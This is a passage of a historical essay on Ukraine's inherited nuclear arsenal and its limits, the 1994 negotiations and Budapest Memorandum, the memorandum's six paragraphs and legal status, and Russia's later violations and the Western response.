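The bombers' cruise missiles suited targets in western Russia better. Ukraine may have had custody of their warheads, but Blair reported that Russia was thought to have removed parts of the missiles' guidance systems. *Ukrainian Nuclear Disarmament* (Shaw, 2023), a review of Budjeryn's book, quotes her remark that these missiles "did not have a lobby", unlike the ballistic missiles that Ukrainian factories produced. Building new ground-based missiles of a suitable range would have raised a legal problem, because the 1987 Intermediate-Range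 Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

Ukraine would also have needed a force that could survive an attack. Its ballistic missiles were in fixed silos, and Russia knew all their locations. They would have been a poor second-strike capability unless Ukraine could launch them on warning, and it had no early-warning system of its own.

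Warheads also need regular servicing and wear out, and the Ukrainian foreign ministry expected those in Ukraine to expire within five to ten years. The plants that serviced and replaced them were in Russia. According to Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, emergency maintenance had to take place at the manufacturer's site, and Ukraine's takeover of the strategic units in 1992 disrupted the whole system. This is a Russian account, and Russia could use the problem to put pressure on Ukraine, but Kravchuk was worried too. He said that Ukraine could become a hostage of its own missiles.

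To make its own replacements, Ukraine would have needed a complete nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of plants that turns uranium ore into reactor fuel or bomb material. It mined uranium and had 15 power reactors, but it could not enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used fuel. Budjeryn says that Ukraine knew how to build the plants for this but had neither the plants nor the money. She is correcting Robin Möser, one of the forum's reviewers, who writes that Ukraine's inheritance allowed it to enrich uranium and separate plutonium "in principle". *Denuclearization Again?* (Budjeryn and Sinovets, 2018) cites a 1993 Ukrainian study which estimated that establishing enrichment would take five to seven years.

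| Task | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining launch control and setting new targets | "Several months", if Russia did not resist | Blair, 1993 |
| Gaining launch control | 6 to 18 months | American studies, 1993 |
| Establishing uranium enrichment | 5 to 7 years | Ukrainian scientists, 1993 |
| Building an SS-24 control system, an enrichment plant and a warhead factory | $3 billion | Ukraine's space agency, 1993 |
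| Reprocessing the material from expired warheads | $400 million to $500 million a year | Ukraine's foreign ministry, 1993 |

These figures are rough. The $3 billion comes from a 2017 interview with a former head of the space agency. The foreign ministry favoured disarmament, so it had a reason to stress the cost, and it is unclear whether its estimate includes building a plant. Even if the figures are right, the timetable was tight. If Ukraine had started work in 1993, it might have had enriched uranium between 1998 and 2000, when some of its warheads would already have been reaching the end of their lives.

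Ukraine would have had to pay for a weapons programme during one of the worst peacetime slumps in modern Europe. Its economy shrank by roughly 40 percent between 1991 and 1994, and prices rose about a hundredfold in 1993 alone. Its reactors, which supplied about 30 percent of its energy, ran on Russian fuel that Moscow could have cut off. The government could perhaps have paid for weapons, as Pakistan and North Korea did while they were poor, but only by putting them ahead of almost everything else.

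### The missile industry

Ukraine was still better placed to build nuclear weapons than most countries that have tried. Its Pivdenne design bureau, the Pivdenmash factory and related plants had produced 70 percent of the Soviet Union's land-based strategic missiles. In Kharkiv, the firm Khartron designed guidance systems and another, Monolit, made equipment for the Soviet command network. Ukraine also had two leading physics institutes and close to 300 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. According to unconfirmed reports, Pivdenne received Soviet warhead designs shortly before the collapse. Sinovets and Budjeryn conclude that Ukraine had far greater capacity than India, Pakistan or North Korea had at the start of their weapons programs.

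The industry also gave Ukraine some leverage over Russia. Pivdenmash serviced Russia's SS-18s, the largest missiles in the former Soviet arsenal. In April 1992 Pivdenne's chief designer, Stanislav Konyukhov, suggested trading this service for Russian maintenance of the warheads in Ukraine. The deal would have met Ukraine's most urgent technical need, but Ukraine would have relied on Russia to maintain weapons meant to deter Russia. Konyukhov wanted to keep the SS-24s only temporarily, then replace them with precision conventional weapons.

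His position was typical of the missile lobby, which mainly wanted orders for its factories. In January 1993 the United States and Russia signed an arms treaty, START II, that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, which the factories specialised in. Sinovets sees the ban as an attempt by Russia to end its dependence on Ukrainian producers. The lobby later supported disarmament because its firms would be able to enter the civilian space-launch market if Ukraine joined the NPT and a missile export-control agreement.

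There is little evidence that Ukraine tried to take control of the weapons. The former chief of its general staff, Anatoliy Lopata, said nobody had ever asked his staff for a plan. In 1993 the CIA and the Russian military reportedly detected Ukrainian attempts to interfere with the command system, but Sinovets and Budjeryn found these reports hard to distinguish from Russian efforts to cause alarm. Kravchuk told Budjeryn in 2017 that his government had never seriously considered independent control. Sinovets had interviewed him a year earlier and concluded that he was apparently interested in exploring a Ukrainian deterrent in early 1992. He may have wondered about it briefly and then dropped the idea.

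Some officers preferred to share the weapons with Russia. Lopata recalled that a Russian deputy defence minister, General Boris Gromov, offered as late as 1994 to leave the strategic forces in Ukraine, with Russia keeping operational control and Ukraine keeping its ability to block a launch. The Ukrainian foreign ministry stopped the idea because it would have meant a military alliance with Moscow. Ukraine could therefore have kept the missiles on its soil without solving any of its technical problems, but the missiles would have remained Russia's deterrent.

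### "The world's third-largest arsenal"

The phrase is accurate as a count of the warheads on each country's territory, but not of the warheads each government could fire. Pifer notes that the strategic warheads alone considerably outnumbered those of Britain, France and China combined. By the same count, De Andreis and Calogero rank Kazakhstan as the fourth-largest nuclear power of 1991, but few people cite that rank as evidence of what Kazakhstan could have done to an invader.

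Budjeryn also rejects the opposite claim, that the weapons were never Ukraine's to give up, because Ukraine had a legal claim, custody of the warheads and the industry to make use of them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), in its summary of a seminar she gave, describes what Ukraine gave up as "at most, a nuclear option". Ukraine would have had enough warheads, since the 46 SS-24s alone carried 460, about twice as many as Britain has today. But it would have needed months to gain control of the missiles and years to build the plants needed to support them, and Russia would have had to let it do so.

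## The 1994 bargain and what the Budapest Memorandum says

Ukraine could not have fired its inherited missiles, but the United States and Russia needed its consent to remove them. They bargained with Ukraine for nearly three years, and the security assurances were only part of what it received in return.

### How Ukraine set its terms

Ukraine's parliament promised in a 1990 declaration, before the country was independent, that Ukraine would be a non-nuclear state. The declaration owed much to public anger over the 1986 reactor explosion at Chornobyl. According to Responsible Statecraft, it also announced an intention to become permanently neutral. In December 1991 Kravchuk and the leaders of the other former Soviet republics set the end of 1994 as the target for dismantling the weapons in Ukraine.

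After independence, Ukrainian officials began to attach conditions to disarmament. Missile officers had told them privately how hard the arsenal would be to maintain, but Pifer suggests that the government kept this quiet to protect its bargaining position. By his account, Ukraine wanted to know what would replace the security the weapons seemed to offer, and who would pay for the uranium in the warheads. It also wanted help paying to destroy the missiles, silos and bombers, and a say in how this was done.

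Secretary of State James Baker wanted only one nuclear power to emerge from the Soviet Union. Some officials in Washington thought a nuclear-armed Ukraine could be a useful check on Russia, but nobody in the government chose to challenge him. The United States also wanted to bring into force START I, a 1991 treaty that would cut the American and Soviet long-range arsenals from more than 10,000 warheads each to 6,000. Russia refused to let it take effect until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had joined the NPT as non-nuclear states, so Ukraine could hold up the treaty.

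On 23 May 1992 the five governments signed the Lisbon Protocol, which made all four former Soviet republics parties to START I. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also promised to join the NPT "in the shortest possible time". In a separate letter, Kravchuk committed Ukraine to eliminating all its nuclear weapons within seven years. In return, Ukraine gained recognition as one of the Soviet Union's legal successors, at least for the purposes of START I. A senior Ukrainian diplomat later said that after Lisbon the only question left was the terms of disarmament.

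Baker was reluctant to include security assurances in those terms because he expected other former Soviet republics to ask for the same. James Timbie, one of his officials, pointed out that Ukraine would automatically receive the American nuclear pledge to non-nuclear states when it joined the NPT. Timbie later suggested adding promises from the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 declaration of principles that the United States, the Soviet Union and most European states had signed. Baker accepted both ideas because they created no new obligations.

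*Security for Disarmament* (Budjeryn, 2018) introduces Ukrainian documents showing that Ukraine's diplomats tried hard to get a robust, legally binding commitment from the United States. In July 1993 they proposed a treaty on security guarantees, but the Americans refused. A treaty would have needed the Senate's approval, and neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted to ask for it. The wording Ukraine eventually received was close to what American officials had described in late 1992. Two years of bargaining brought Ukraine more money but only small improvements in the assurances.

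### Parliament's conditions and the January deal

Kravchuk and Yeltsin tried to reach a deal without the Americans, agreeing at Massandra in Crimea in September 1993 that Russia would supply reactor fuel in exchange for the warheads. The agreement collapsed almost immediately. Critics in Kyiv said Kravchuk had got too little, and the two governments quarrelled over whether Ukraine had promised to transfer "all" the weapons. The United States then took a direct part in the talks.

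On 18 November 1993 Ukraine's parliament ratified START I, but with conditions that the American and Russian governments found unacceptable. It rejected the promise to join the NPT quickly and claimed ownership of the weapons. It said Ukraine had to eliminate only 36 percent of its launchers and 42 percent of its warheads, which would have left it with about 1,100 strategic warheads. It also demanded security guarantees, money for dismantlement, and payment for the uranium in the tactical warheads that had already gone to Russia.

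These demands may have helped Kravchuk, who could tell the Americans that parliament would reject a poor offer. In the 2025 forum with his colleagues, Pifer wonders whether the president and parliament were playing "good cop" and "bad cop". In 2019 he asked a former senior Ukrainian official about this, who avoided the question.

Negotiators from the three countries met in Washington on 3 and 4 January 1994 and agreed on nearly everything. The two remaining problems were about secrecy. Ukraine was willing to hand over every warhead by 1 June 1996 but did not want its public to know the date. Russia was willing to pay for the tactical warheads by cancelling debt, but feared that other former Soviet republics would demand the same. The Americans suggested putting both promises in private letters between the presidents.

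Kravchuk had second thoughts when Clinton stopped in Kyiv on 12 January. Clinton warned him that backing out could badly damage relations with the United States, and Kravchuk agreed to go ahead. Two days later in Moscow, Kravchuk, Clinton and Yeltsin signed the Trilateral Statement. The table combines the statement's terms, as printed in the National Security Archive's *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), with later figures from Pifer and the US government's Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1994).

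| What changed hands | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic warheads | Ukraine | Russia | About 1,900, at least 200 of them within ten months |
| Reactor fuel, for the uranium in those warheads | Russia | Ukraine | Fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium within ten months, and more later |
| Debt relief, for the uranium in the tactical warheads | Russia | Ukraine | $400 million to $520 million |
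| Advance on an existing uranium purchase, to start the fuel deliveries | United States | Russia | $60 million |
| Dismantlement aid | United States | Ukraine | At least $175 million promised in January, and about $350 million committed or planned by March |
| Aid for economic and political reform | United States | Ukraine | About $350 million planned by March |
| Security assurances | United States, Russia and Britain | Ukraine | Due once Ukraine joined the NPT and START I took effect |

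The debt relief was worth between a fifth and a third of the $1.5 billion to $2 billion that Ukraine owed Russia for natural gas. It cost Russia less than its face value, because Ukraine's economy was so weak that Russia was unlikely to collect the money. The fuel was more clearly valuable. *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (National Security Archive, 2024) describes it as providing electricity in Ukraine for the next decade.

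Both sides largely kept to the schedule. Russia received the first 60 warheads in March 1994, and fuel began reaching Ukraine by April. Ukrainian experts could monitor the dismantling in Russia, which the Russian military considered an almost unprecedented concession. A dispute over debt relief nearly stopped the last transfers in May 1996, but the two governments settled it in time.

Ukraine therefore got something in return for the weapons. Pifer thinks its biggest gain was normal relations with the West, including a partnership with NATO and a place among the largest recipients of American aid. He helped negotiate the deal and has a reason to judge it kindly, but the Clinton administration did decide in 1993 to tie progress on other matters to progress on the weapons. Part of Ukraine's reward was thus relief from American pressure. Ivan Zayetz, a leader of the parliamentary opposition,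 complained that Kravchuk had "shamefully surrendered to American and Russian pressure", according to the Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament*.

### Joining the NPT

Kravchuk still had to persuade parliament. In his *Letter of President L. Kravchuk to Speaker of the Verkhovna Rada* (1994), dated 24 January, he argued that the deal met the November conditions and asked parliament to remove its reservations about the NPT. On 3 February parliament ratified START I again, this time without the conditions, but did not approve joining the NPT.

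Leonid Kuchma, who had once run the Pivdenmash missile factory, defeated Kravchuk in the presidential election that July. He pressed parliament to act, and on 16 November it voted 301 to 8 to join the treaty. But in the new law parliament called Ukraine an owner of nuclear weapons, and Russia said this left it unclear whether Ukraine was joining as a nuclear or a non-nuclear state. American and British lawyers were willing to accept the wording. To satisfy Russia, Ukraine stated in an attached diplomatic note that it was joining as a non-nuclear state. Negotiators finished the note only hours before the signing ceremony in Budapest on 5 December.

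### The six paragraphs

The Budapest Memorandum has a short preamble and six numbered paragraphs. The preamble notes Ukraine's accession to the NPT and its commitment to eliminate all nuclear weapons on its territory. In the first five paragraphs, only the United States, Russia and Britain make promises. Pifer reproduces the full English text.

Paragraph 1 commits the three powers to respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and "existing borders", in line with the Helsinki Final Act. Soldatenko (2023), in *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28*, explains why the words "existing borders" mattered to Ukraine. In 1991 Russia had recognised Ukraine's borders only within the Russian-dominated Commonwealth of Independent States, and it wanted the memorandum to repeat that condition. Ukraine refused, and obtained Russia's unconditional recognition of borders that included Crimea.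 The paragraph does not require anyone to defend or restore those borders.

In paragraph 2, the three powers reaffirm their duty not to threaten or use force against Ukraine's territory or political independence. They also promise never to use any of their weapons against it "except in self-defense" or as the UN Charter otherwise allows. This is the negative assurance that covers a conventional invasion. It largely repeats a Charter rule that already bound all three, and it does not specify who would judge whether a claim of self-defence was valid.

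Paragraph 3 rules out economic coercion, but only where its purpose is to subordinate Ukraine's sovereign rights to the coercing state's interests. A government could therefore cut off trade or fuel and claim a different purpose. This was a practical concern in 1994, because Russia had sometimes reduced its gas deliveries and could cite Ukraine's unpaid bills as the reason.

Paragraph 4 is the only one that promises outside help. The three powers must seek immediate UN Security Council action to assist Ukraine if it suffers aggression or "a threat of aggression in which nuclear weapons are used". Grammatically, the nuclear condition could apply only to the threat, so that any act of aggression would trigger the duty. In *From Russia Without Law* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2022), the lawyer Ralf Lewandowski considers this reading but prefers the narrower one, under which the aggression must also be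 nuclear. He notes that American and Russian officials have since restated the promise in that narrower form. The wording comes from the 1968 pledge on nuclear aggression, which also supports the narrower reading.

On the narrower reading, paragraph 4 does not apply to a conventional invasion. Even after a nuclear attack, it requires the signatories only to seek action from the UN Security Council, which Russia could veto.

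Paragraph 5 repeats the three powers' pledge not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT. It makes an exception for a non-nuclear state that attacks one of the three powers, its forces or its allies "in association or alliance with a nuclear weapon state". The exception could matter to a country hoping for close ties with NATO, since Russia might try to invoke it if Ukraine fought Russian forces with Western support.

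Under paragraph 6, all four signatories "will consult" if a question arises about the commitments. The paragraph sets no deadline, no level of representation and no penalty for staying away, and it does not require the consultations to produce an outcome. Ukraine still valued this addition because it provided a claim to American and British involvement in Ukraine's disputes with Russia.

The memorandum does not promise troops, weapons or sanctions if a signatory violates its commitments. It also omits some restrictions that could have hurt Ukraine. Soldatenko notes that it neither requires Ukraine to be neutral nor limits the help Ukraine may receive from abroad.

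American negotiators also promised orally that the United States would take a strong interest and respond if Russia violated the agreement, as both Pifer and his Ukrainian counterpart, Borys Tarasyuk, recall. The promise was meant to outlast Yeltsin, but Pifer told Averre that the two sides never discussed the response in detail, because they were dealing with Yeltsin, who accepted Ukraine's right to exist within its borders. Kuchma likewise told Averre that he had "no doubts" about Yeltsin's friendliness and had put his faith in international rules.

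France and China gave Ukraine similar assurances in separate statements, so Ukraine had promises from all five permanent members of the Security Council. But neither signed the memorandum, so the duty to consult in its paragraph 6 did not apply to them.

### "Assurances" and "guarantees"

The memorandum's English title refers to "security assurances", while the Ukrainian and Russian titles use words that mean "guarantees". The American negotiators had dealt with the same difference in January, while checking the three versions of the Trilateral Statement. They stated for the negotiating record that "guarantee" in Ukrainian and Russian was to be understood in the sense of the English "assurance", and both delegations confirmed this. Pifer told Averre that the American side wanted "nothing to suggest that there would be a military commitment".

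Pifer attributes the difference to translation, because "assurance" and "guarantee" both normally become "guarantee" in Ukrainian and Russian. Soldatenko disagrees, saying that both languages have closer equivalents of "assurance", *zapevnennia* in Ukrainian and *zavereniia* in Russian. He thinks the negotiators probably chose different words to create ambiguity. Ukraine's parliament had demanded guarantees, and he doubts it would have accepted anything that sounded weaker.

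Ukraine's leaders presented the deal at home as a guarantee. Ten days after his delegation accepted the American interpretation, Kravchuk wrote to parliament's speaker that the agreement included "guarantees" (in the published translation) of national security. The stronger word also came up when the presidents met in January. The American record of the meeting (Clinton Library, 1994) includes a statement that Russia and the United States would give "full guarantees of security".

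The January declaration is good evidence that Ukraine's negotiators knew the Americans were not offering to fight. It is less conclusive about the memorandum, a later document with three equally valid texts. But the choice between "assurances" and "guarantees" makes little difference to what the signatories owed. In the English text, "assurances" appears only in the title, and none of the six paragraphs obliges the signatories to defend Ukraine.

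### Whether the memorandum is legally binding

Several pieces of evidence suggest that the memorandum is not legally binding. State Department lawyers checked the English wording to keep the commitments political, and Lewandowski reports that British officials took a similar position. Paragraphs 1 and 3 draw on the Helsinki Final Act, which is itself widely regarded as a political document. The English and Russian texts say that the memorandum "will become applicable" on signature, instead of the usual treaty phrase "enter into force". Russia has since called the memorandum a political declaration. Even Ukraine's parliament referred to the memorandum's "political obligations" in 2010, when it was asking for stronger commitments.

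Soldatenko sets out the opposing case, that the memorandum is legally binding. The Ukrainian text uses the phrase "enters into force", which the International Court of Justice has treated as a sign of a binding agreement. More importantly, parliament's law on joining the NPT was to take effect only after the nuclear powers had given Ukraine guarantees in an "international legal document". Parliament deliberately chose that phrase over "memorandum" after one member complained that a memorandum meant "we sat, chatted, and that's it".

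Ukraine also registered the memorandum with the United Nations as a treaty on 2 October 2014, after Russia seized Crimea (*Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession*, 1994). The UN holds that registration cannot turn a document into a treaty if it was not one already. However, in a case between Somalia and Kenya, the International Court of Justice counted registration, and a long period without objections, as evidence that a memorandum was binding. Soldatenko points out that the United States and Britain have not objected to Ukraine's registration.

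Soldatenko concludes that the signatories deliberately left open whether the memorandum was legally binding. This let Ukraine's government tell its parliament that it had a treaty, and let the American government avoid a Senate vote. Lewandowski thinks the drafting history shows that the assurances were only political. He has the better evidence about what the Americans and British meant, but international courts also look at the text and the circumstances, and have sometimes disregarded what officials later said they had intended.

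If the memorandum is not binding, Ukraine's entry into the NPT is harder to explain, because the legal document that its parliament required never existed. Parliament had also stated that it would treat any threat or use of force by a nuclear power as an extraordinary event endangering Ukraine's supreme interests, which is a ground for withdrawal under the NPT.

If the memorandum is binding, Russia is legally obliged to respect Ukraine's borders, avoid economic coercion and attend consultations. The UN Charter already prohibited Russia from using force. The United States and Britain's main legal duties to help Ukraine would be to consult and, after nuclear aggression, to go to the Security Council.

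## How the assurances were broken and what the signatories did

Russia put pressure on Ukraine's borders and economy more than ten years before it annexed Crimea. Those disputes ended in compromise, and few people outside Ukraine treated them as tests of the Budapest Memorandum.

### Tuzla and the gas disputes

On 29 September 2003 Russian workers began building a dam towards Tuzla, a small Ukrainian island in the strait between Crimea and Russia. Hanna Shelest, a Ukrainian security researcher, writes in CEPA's *Lessons from Russia’s First Assault on Ukraine* (2023) that the dam grew by 150 metres a day while Moscow blamed local officials. Russia said Tuzla was only an extension of a Russian spit, according to the Mission of the President of Ukraine in Crimea. Ukraine sent border guards, and President Kuchma told Vladimir Putin by telephone that the guards were prepared to use force. Construction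 stopped about 100 metres short of the island.

In *Tuzla Island conflict*, Harasymiw (2024) says Russia first violated the memorandum by building a dam to the island without Ukraine's consent. Russia never landed on the island, but the dam is hard to reconcile with a promise to respect existing borders.

Shelest says that nobody invoked the memorandum during the Tuzla crisis. Soldatenko, however, cites a former senior Ukrainian diplomat, Oleksandr Chalyi, who recalled that Ukraine did invoke the consultation clause and that informal talks with Russian and American diplomats did much to end the crisis. Both accounts could be partly right if the talks were never public. If Chalyi is correct, Tuzla is the one known case in which the clause helped Ukraine, though Kuchma's threat of force probably helped too. Ukraine kept the island, but in December it signed a treaty with Russia that barred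 foreign warships from the Sea of Azov unless both countries agreed, which allowed Russia to keep NATO ships out.

The promise not to use economic coercion came into question next. In January 2006, a year after the Orange Revolution brought a pro-Western president to power, Russia's state gas company, Gazprom, cut off Ukraine's supply for three days. It had demanded $230 per thousand cubic metres instead of $50. In January 2009 it cut Ukraine off for nearly three weeks in a dispute over prices and unpaid bills. Stulberg (2014), in *Природный газ и кризис в Украине*, describes the common view that gas was Moscow's strongest leverage and let it coerce Kyiv with impunity.

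Whether Russia broke its promise depends on why it acted. Belarus, a close ally of Russia, still paid less than $50 for gas in 2006, which suggests a political motive. But Gazprom roughly doubled Belarus's price a year later, and Ukraine did owe money. Stronger evidence came in April 2010, when Russia gave Ukraine a large discount on gas in return for Ukraine letting the Black Sea Fleet stay in Crimea until at least 2042. Ukraine agreed to that deal, but it shows Russia was willing to use gas prices to obtain military concessions.

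### The promise renewed in 2009

Ukraine had received its assurances as part of the settlement that brought the START I treaty into force, and the treaty was due to expire in December 2009. In a joint statement, printed in *Russian, U.S. Presidents issue joint statement* (2009), Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev confirmed that the assurances "will remain in effect after December 4, 2009".

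In May 2014 an interviewer asked Medvedev, then Russia's prime minister, whether he could guarantee that Moscow would not take over two regions of eastern Ukraine. He replied that "we have never taken up any obligations in that respect", Dolgov (2014) reports.

In 2023, Clinton said Putin had told him in 2011 that Russia's leaders did not consider themselves bound by the memorandum (Mathers, 2025, *Ukraine peace deal will hinge on security guarantees*). This is not firm evidence, because Clinton was recalling a private conversation from twelve years earlier. If he remembered it correctly, Putin had dismissed the promise three years before the change of government in Kyiv that he later used to justify breaking it.

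### Crimea and the Paris meeting

In February 2014, after months of protests, President Viktor Yanukovych fled Kyiv and parliament removed him from office. Within days, Russian soldiers without insignia seized government buildings and bases in Crimea. Putin later admitted they were Russian.

In early March, Ukraine called for consultations under the memorandum. At the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the United States and Britain said they fully supported a high-level meeting, according to UN Geneva (2014). On 5 March the American secretary of state, John Kerry, met his British and Ukrainian counterparts, William Hague and Andrii Deshchytsia, in Paris. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, was also in Paris but did not attend. The UK government's *Joint statement by Foreign Ministers of UK, US and Ukraine* (2014) records that the United States invited Russia but Russia declined.

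A source in the Russian foreign ministry gave a different version in Interfax's *Russian Foreign Ministry source responds to reports Ukraine talks rejected* (2014). He said the Americans had tried to add Deshchytsia to another meeting that day by mentioning that he "happened" to be one floor above, and that the Ukrainians themselves had never asked to see Lavrov. This may explain why Lavrov felt ambushed, but the source did not deny that Russia was invited to the consultation, and the memorandum does not require the invitation to come from Ukraine.

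Kerry opened the consultation by reading out the promises about force and economic coercion. He then spoke of "very clear legal obligations" (*Remarks With British Foreign Secretary William Hague*, 2014). His wording was surprising because State Department lawyers had taken care in 1994 to keep the commitments political rather than legal. He may have been thinking of the ban on force, which the UN Charter makes binding anyway.

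The three ministers called for direct talks between Kyiv and Moscow and for international observers in Crimea and eastern Ukraine, and praised the new Ukrainian government for not escalating. The Sofia Globe's *US, UK, Ukraine urge direct Kyiv-Moscow talks* (2014) reports that Kerry met Lavrov separately and urged him to talk to Deshchytsia. Lavrov said afterwards that he and Kerry had agreed to help Ukraine carry out the deal Yanukovych made with the opposition just before he fled. The Moscow Times' *US, Russia Agree to Help Ukraine Uphold Reconciliation Agreement, Lavrov Says* reports that an American official denied this.

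The consultation had no effect in Crimea. On 15 March Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution declaring the coming referendum there invalid, and three days later it annexed the peninsula.

### Donbas and the full-scale invasion

That spring Russia began arming separatists in Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. Pifer writes in Brookings' *Mr. Lavrov, Russia, and the Budapest Memorandum* (2016) that Russia also supplied leaders, money and regular army units, and imposed a trade embargo on Ukraine. By the end of 2019 the fighting had killed more than 13,000 people and driven about two million from their homes.

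In late 2021, as its troops massed near Ukraine, Russia published two draft treaties that would have placed legally binding obligations on the United States and NATO, according to Responsible Statecraft's *The Budapest Memo holds keys to ending the Ukraine war*. Russia was demanding firmer commitments than Ukraine had received in 1994.

On 19 February 2022 Zelenskyy told the Munich Security Conference that Ukraine had tried and failed three times since 2014 to convene the memorandum's signatories, and would now try a fourth time. Russia invaded five days later. On 25 February it vetoed a Security Council resolution against the invasion.

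By then Russia had broken its promises to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, and had refused to consult. It has not used nuclear weapons, but two days after the veto Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. He directed his nuclear warnings mainly at Western governments that might intervene, but the warnings still helped Russia wage war on a country that had given up its own nuclear weapons.

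### Russia's justifications

At a press conference on 4 March 2014, Putin said that if Ukraine had undergone a revolution, as Western governments claimed, a new state had arisen on its territory, as in Russia in 1917. He said Russia had signed no binding agreements with that state, according to Euromaidan Press' *Key issues of Putin’s Press Conference on Tuesday, March 4* (2014).

Pifer replies that international agreements are between states, not governments. By Putin's reasoning, Russia would have to renew its agreements every time another country changed its government. Russia did not follow this reasoning a month later, when it formally cancelled its agreements with Ukraine on the Black Sea Fleet. Cancelling them would have been unnecessary if the new Ukraine had never been a party to them. Soldatenko adds that Russia has never withdrawn from the memorandum.

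Russia has also argued that the memorandum covers only nuclear weapons. Lavrov said in January 2016 that it "contains only one obligation", not to use them against Ukraine. The text contradicts this. Lavrov's own ministry had acknowledged "other obligations" in the memorandum in a statement of 1 April 2014, but called them a copy of general European principles, unconnected with the NPT (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2014).

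The ministry's version is more defensible, since most of the promises did repeat older ones, but repeating a promise does not cancel it. Budjeryn and Umland (2021), in *Damage Control*, also reject the idea that the promises had nothing to do with non-proliferation. They consider the memorandum a set of political commitments, but think it matters because it explicitly linked Ukraine's sovereignty and security to the NPT.

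Russian officials also denied that Russia had caused Ukraine's loss of Crimea. TASS's *Russia not to blame for loss of territorial integrity by Ukraine* reports that a ministry spokesman attributed it to "complicated internal processes" in Ukraine. Many people in Crimea did favour Russia, but they voted under the control of Russian troops, whose presence was itself a breach. According to Derechos, the ministry accused the United States and the European Union of breaking the memorandum first, by threatening Yanukovych's government with sanctions and encouraging the protesters. The EU never signed the memorandum. Even if American pressure had amounted to economic coercion, international law would not have allowed Russia to respond by taking territory.

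Russia's broadest justification is NATO enlargement. In 2008 NATO declared that Ukraine would one day become a member. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general who worked on treaties at the defence ministry, told Averre that Russia does not want "to be encircled by NATO" or to have forces on its borders that could attack it. Many governments would feel threatened by a rival alliance moving up to their border, whatever the alliance's intentions. This fear may explain part of Russia's conduct, but it does not release Russia from its promises.

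Russia could have asked for Ukrainian neutrality in 1994. Yeltsin publicly attacked the prospect of NATO enlargement at the same Budapest summit where he signed the memorandum, as Pifer recounts in *The Trilateral Process*. Yet the memorandum does not limit Ukraine's alliances. In February 2014, Ukrainian law barred the country from joining any military bloc, and parliament repealed that rule only after Russia annexed Crimea.

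Putin claimed that the 2022 invasion was self-defence, which the memorandum exempts from its ban on force. He said Russia was protecting two separatist "republics" in Donbas, which it had recognised as states three days before the invasion. In March the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, and the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend it.

### Whether the United States and Britain did enough

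The complaint against the United States and Britain is different, because they did not invade Ukraine and had promised it little. Both countries did help Ukraine, though only modestly until 2022. Euromaidan Press' *We do not trust empty pledges anymore* overstates the complaint, as many do, when it says the guarantors "failed to act".

Obama announced the first sanctions, against eleven people, on 17 March 2014. Later that year Western governments restricted both lending to Russia's large state banks and sales of oil technology to Russia. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2015 that the sanctions and Russia's retaliation had initially reduced Russia's output by 1 to 1.5 percent. Obama refused to send Ukraine lethal weapons, and the first American anti-tank missiles arrived only in 2018, under Donald Trump.

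The United States provided Ukraine with $3 billion in reform and military aid and $3 billion in loan guarantees from 2014 to 2019, according to Pifer's *Why care about Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum* (Brookings, 2019). The table compares military help and sanctions before and after the full-scale invasion. Its figure for early American military aid comes from *Ukraine got a signed commitment in 1994 to ensure its security* (The Conversation), and the later amounts are official totals.

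| | 2014 to early 2022 | From the 2022 invasion to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| American military aid | More than $2.5 billion | About $67 billion |
| British military aid | Mostly training, for about 22,000 soldiers | About £13 billion committed |
| Western sanctions | Freezes on individuals' assets, limits on bank lending and oil technology | Freeze on about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, wide trade bans |

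American military aid to Ukraine was about $0.3 billion a year before the 2022 invasion and more than $20 billion a year after it, so the United States could have afforded to do more in the first eight years of the war.

Pifer argues in CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths* (2024) that the United States and Britain did not violate the memorandum, because it never committed them to fight. They also met their duty to consult. He puts the aid since 2022 at well over $100 billion, including financial help, and considers it consistent with what American officials told Ukraine in the 1990s. There was also a case for caution in 2014, when Ukraine had only a few thousand troops ready for battle. Obama argued that Russia cared more about Ukraine than the United States did and could always escalate further there than the West.

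The strongest evidence for the charge is the American negotiators' oral promise to respond if Russia broke its word. Soldatenko says there is no public record of who made the promise or how far it went, but Pifer thinks the response should include military assistance. By that standard, four years without lethal arms was a poor response. Soldatenko goes further, arguing that the United States and Britain must help because Ukraine gave up its weapons in exchange for the assurances. Britain's obligation rests mainly on that exchange, since the oral promise was American.

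Doubts about American help returned in March 2025, when the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for about a week to push Ukraine towards negotiations. The suspension broke no clause of the memorandum, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise to respond to Russian violations.

The United States and Britain therefore kept their written commitments, which required very little. The United States was slow to honour its oral promise, and by the time it spent heavily on doing so, Russia had held Crimea for eight years. Earlier and larger aid might have made Russia expect a harder war in 2022, but it might also have led Russia to invade sooner.

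### How the signatories judge it now

Clinton told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ in April 2023 that he regretted his part in persuading Ukraine to give up its weapons. In a statement on the memorandum's anniversary in December 2026, he wrote that Ukrainians had kept their word and "have every right to expect the rest of us to keep ours", as quoted by The New Voice of Ukraine. "The rest of us" includes the United States, so Clinton evidently thinks it still owes Ukraine something.

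Kuchma defended his signature in his December 2026 interview with Averre, saying he would never have signed a document that was doomed to fail and could not have foreseen how Russia would change under Putin. Yet Mathers quotes him as saying in 1994, after the deal, "If tomorrow Russia goes into Crimea, no one will raise an eyebrow." He may have trusted Yeltsin and still doubted that the West would react if a later Russian leader attacked.

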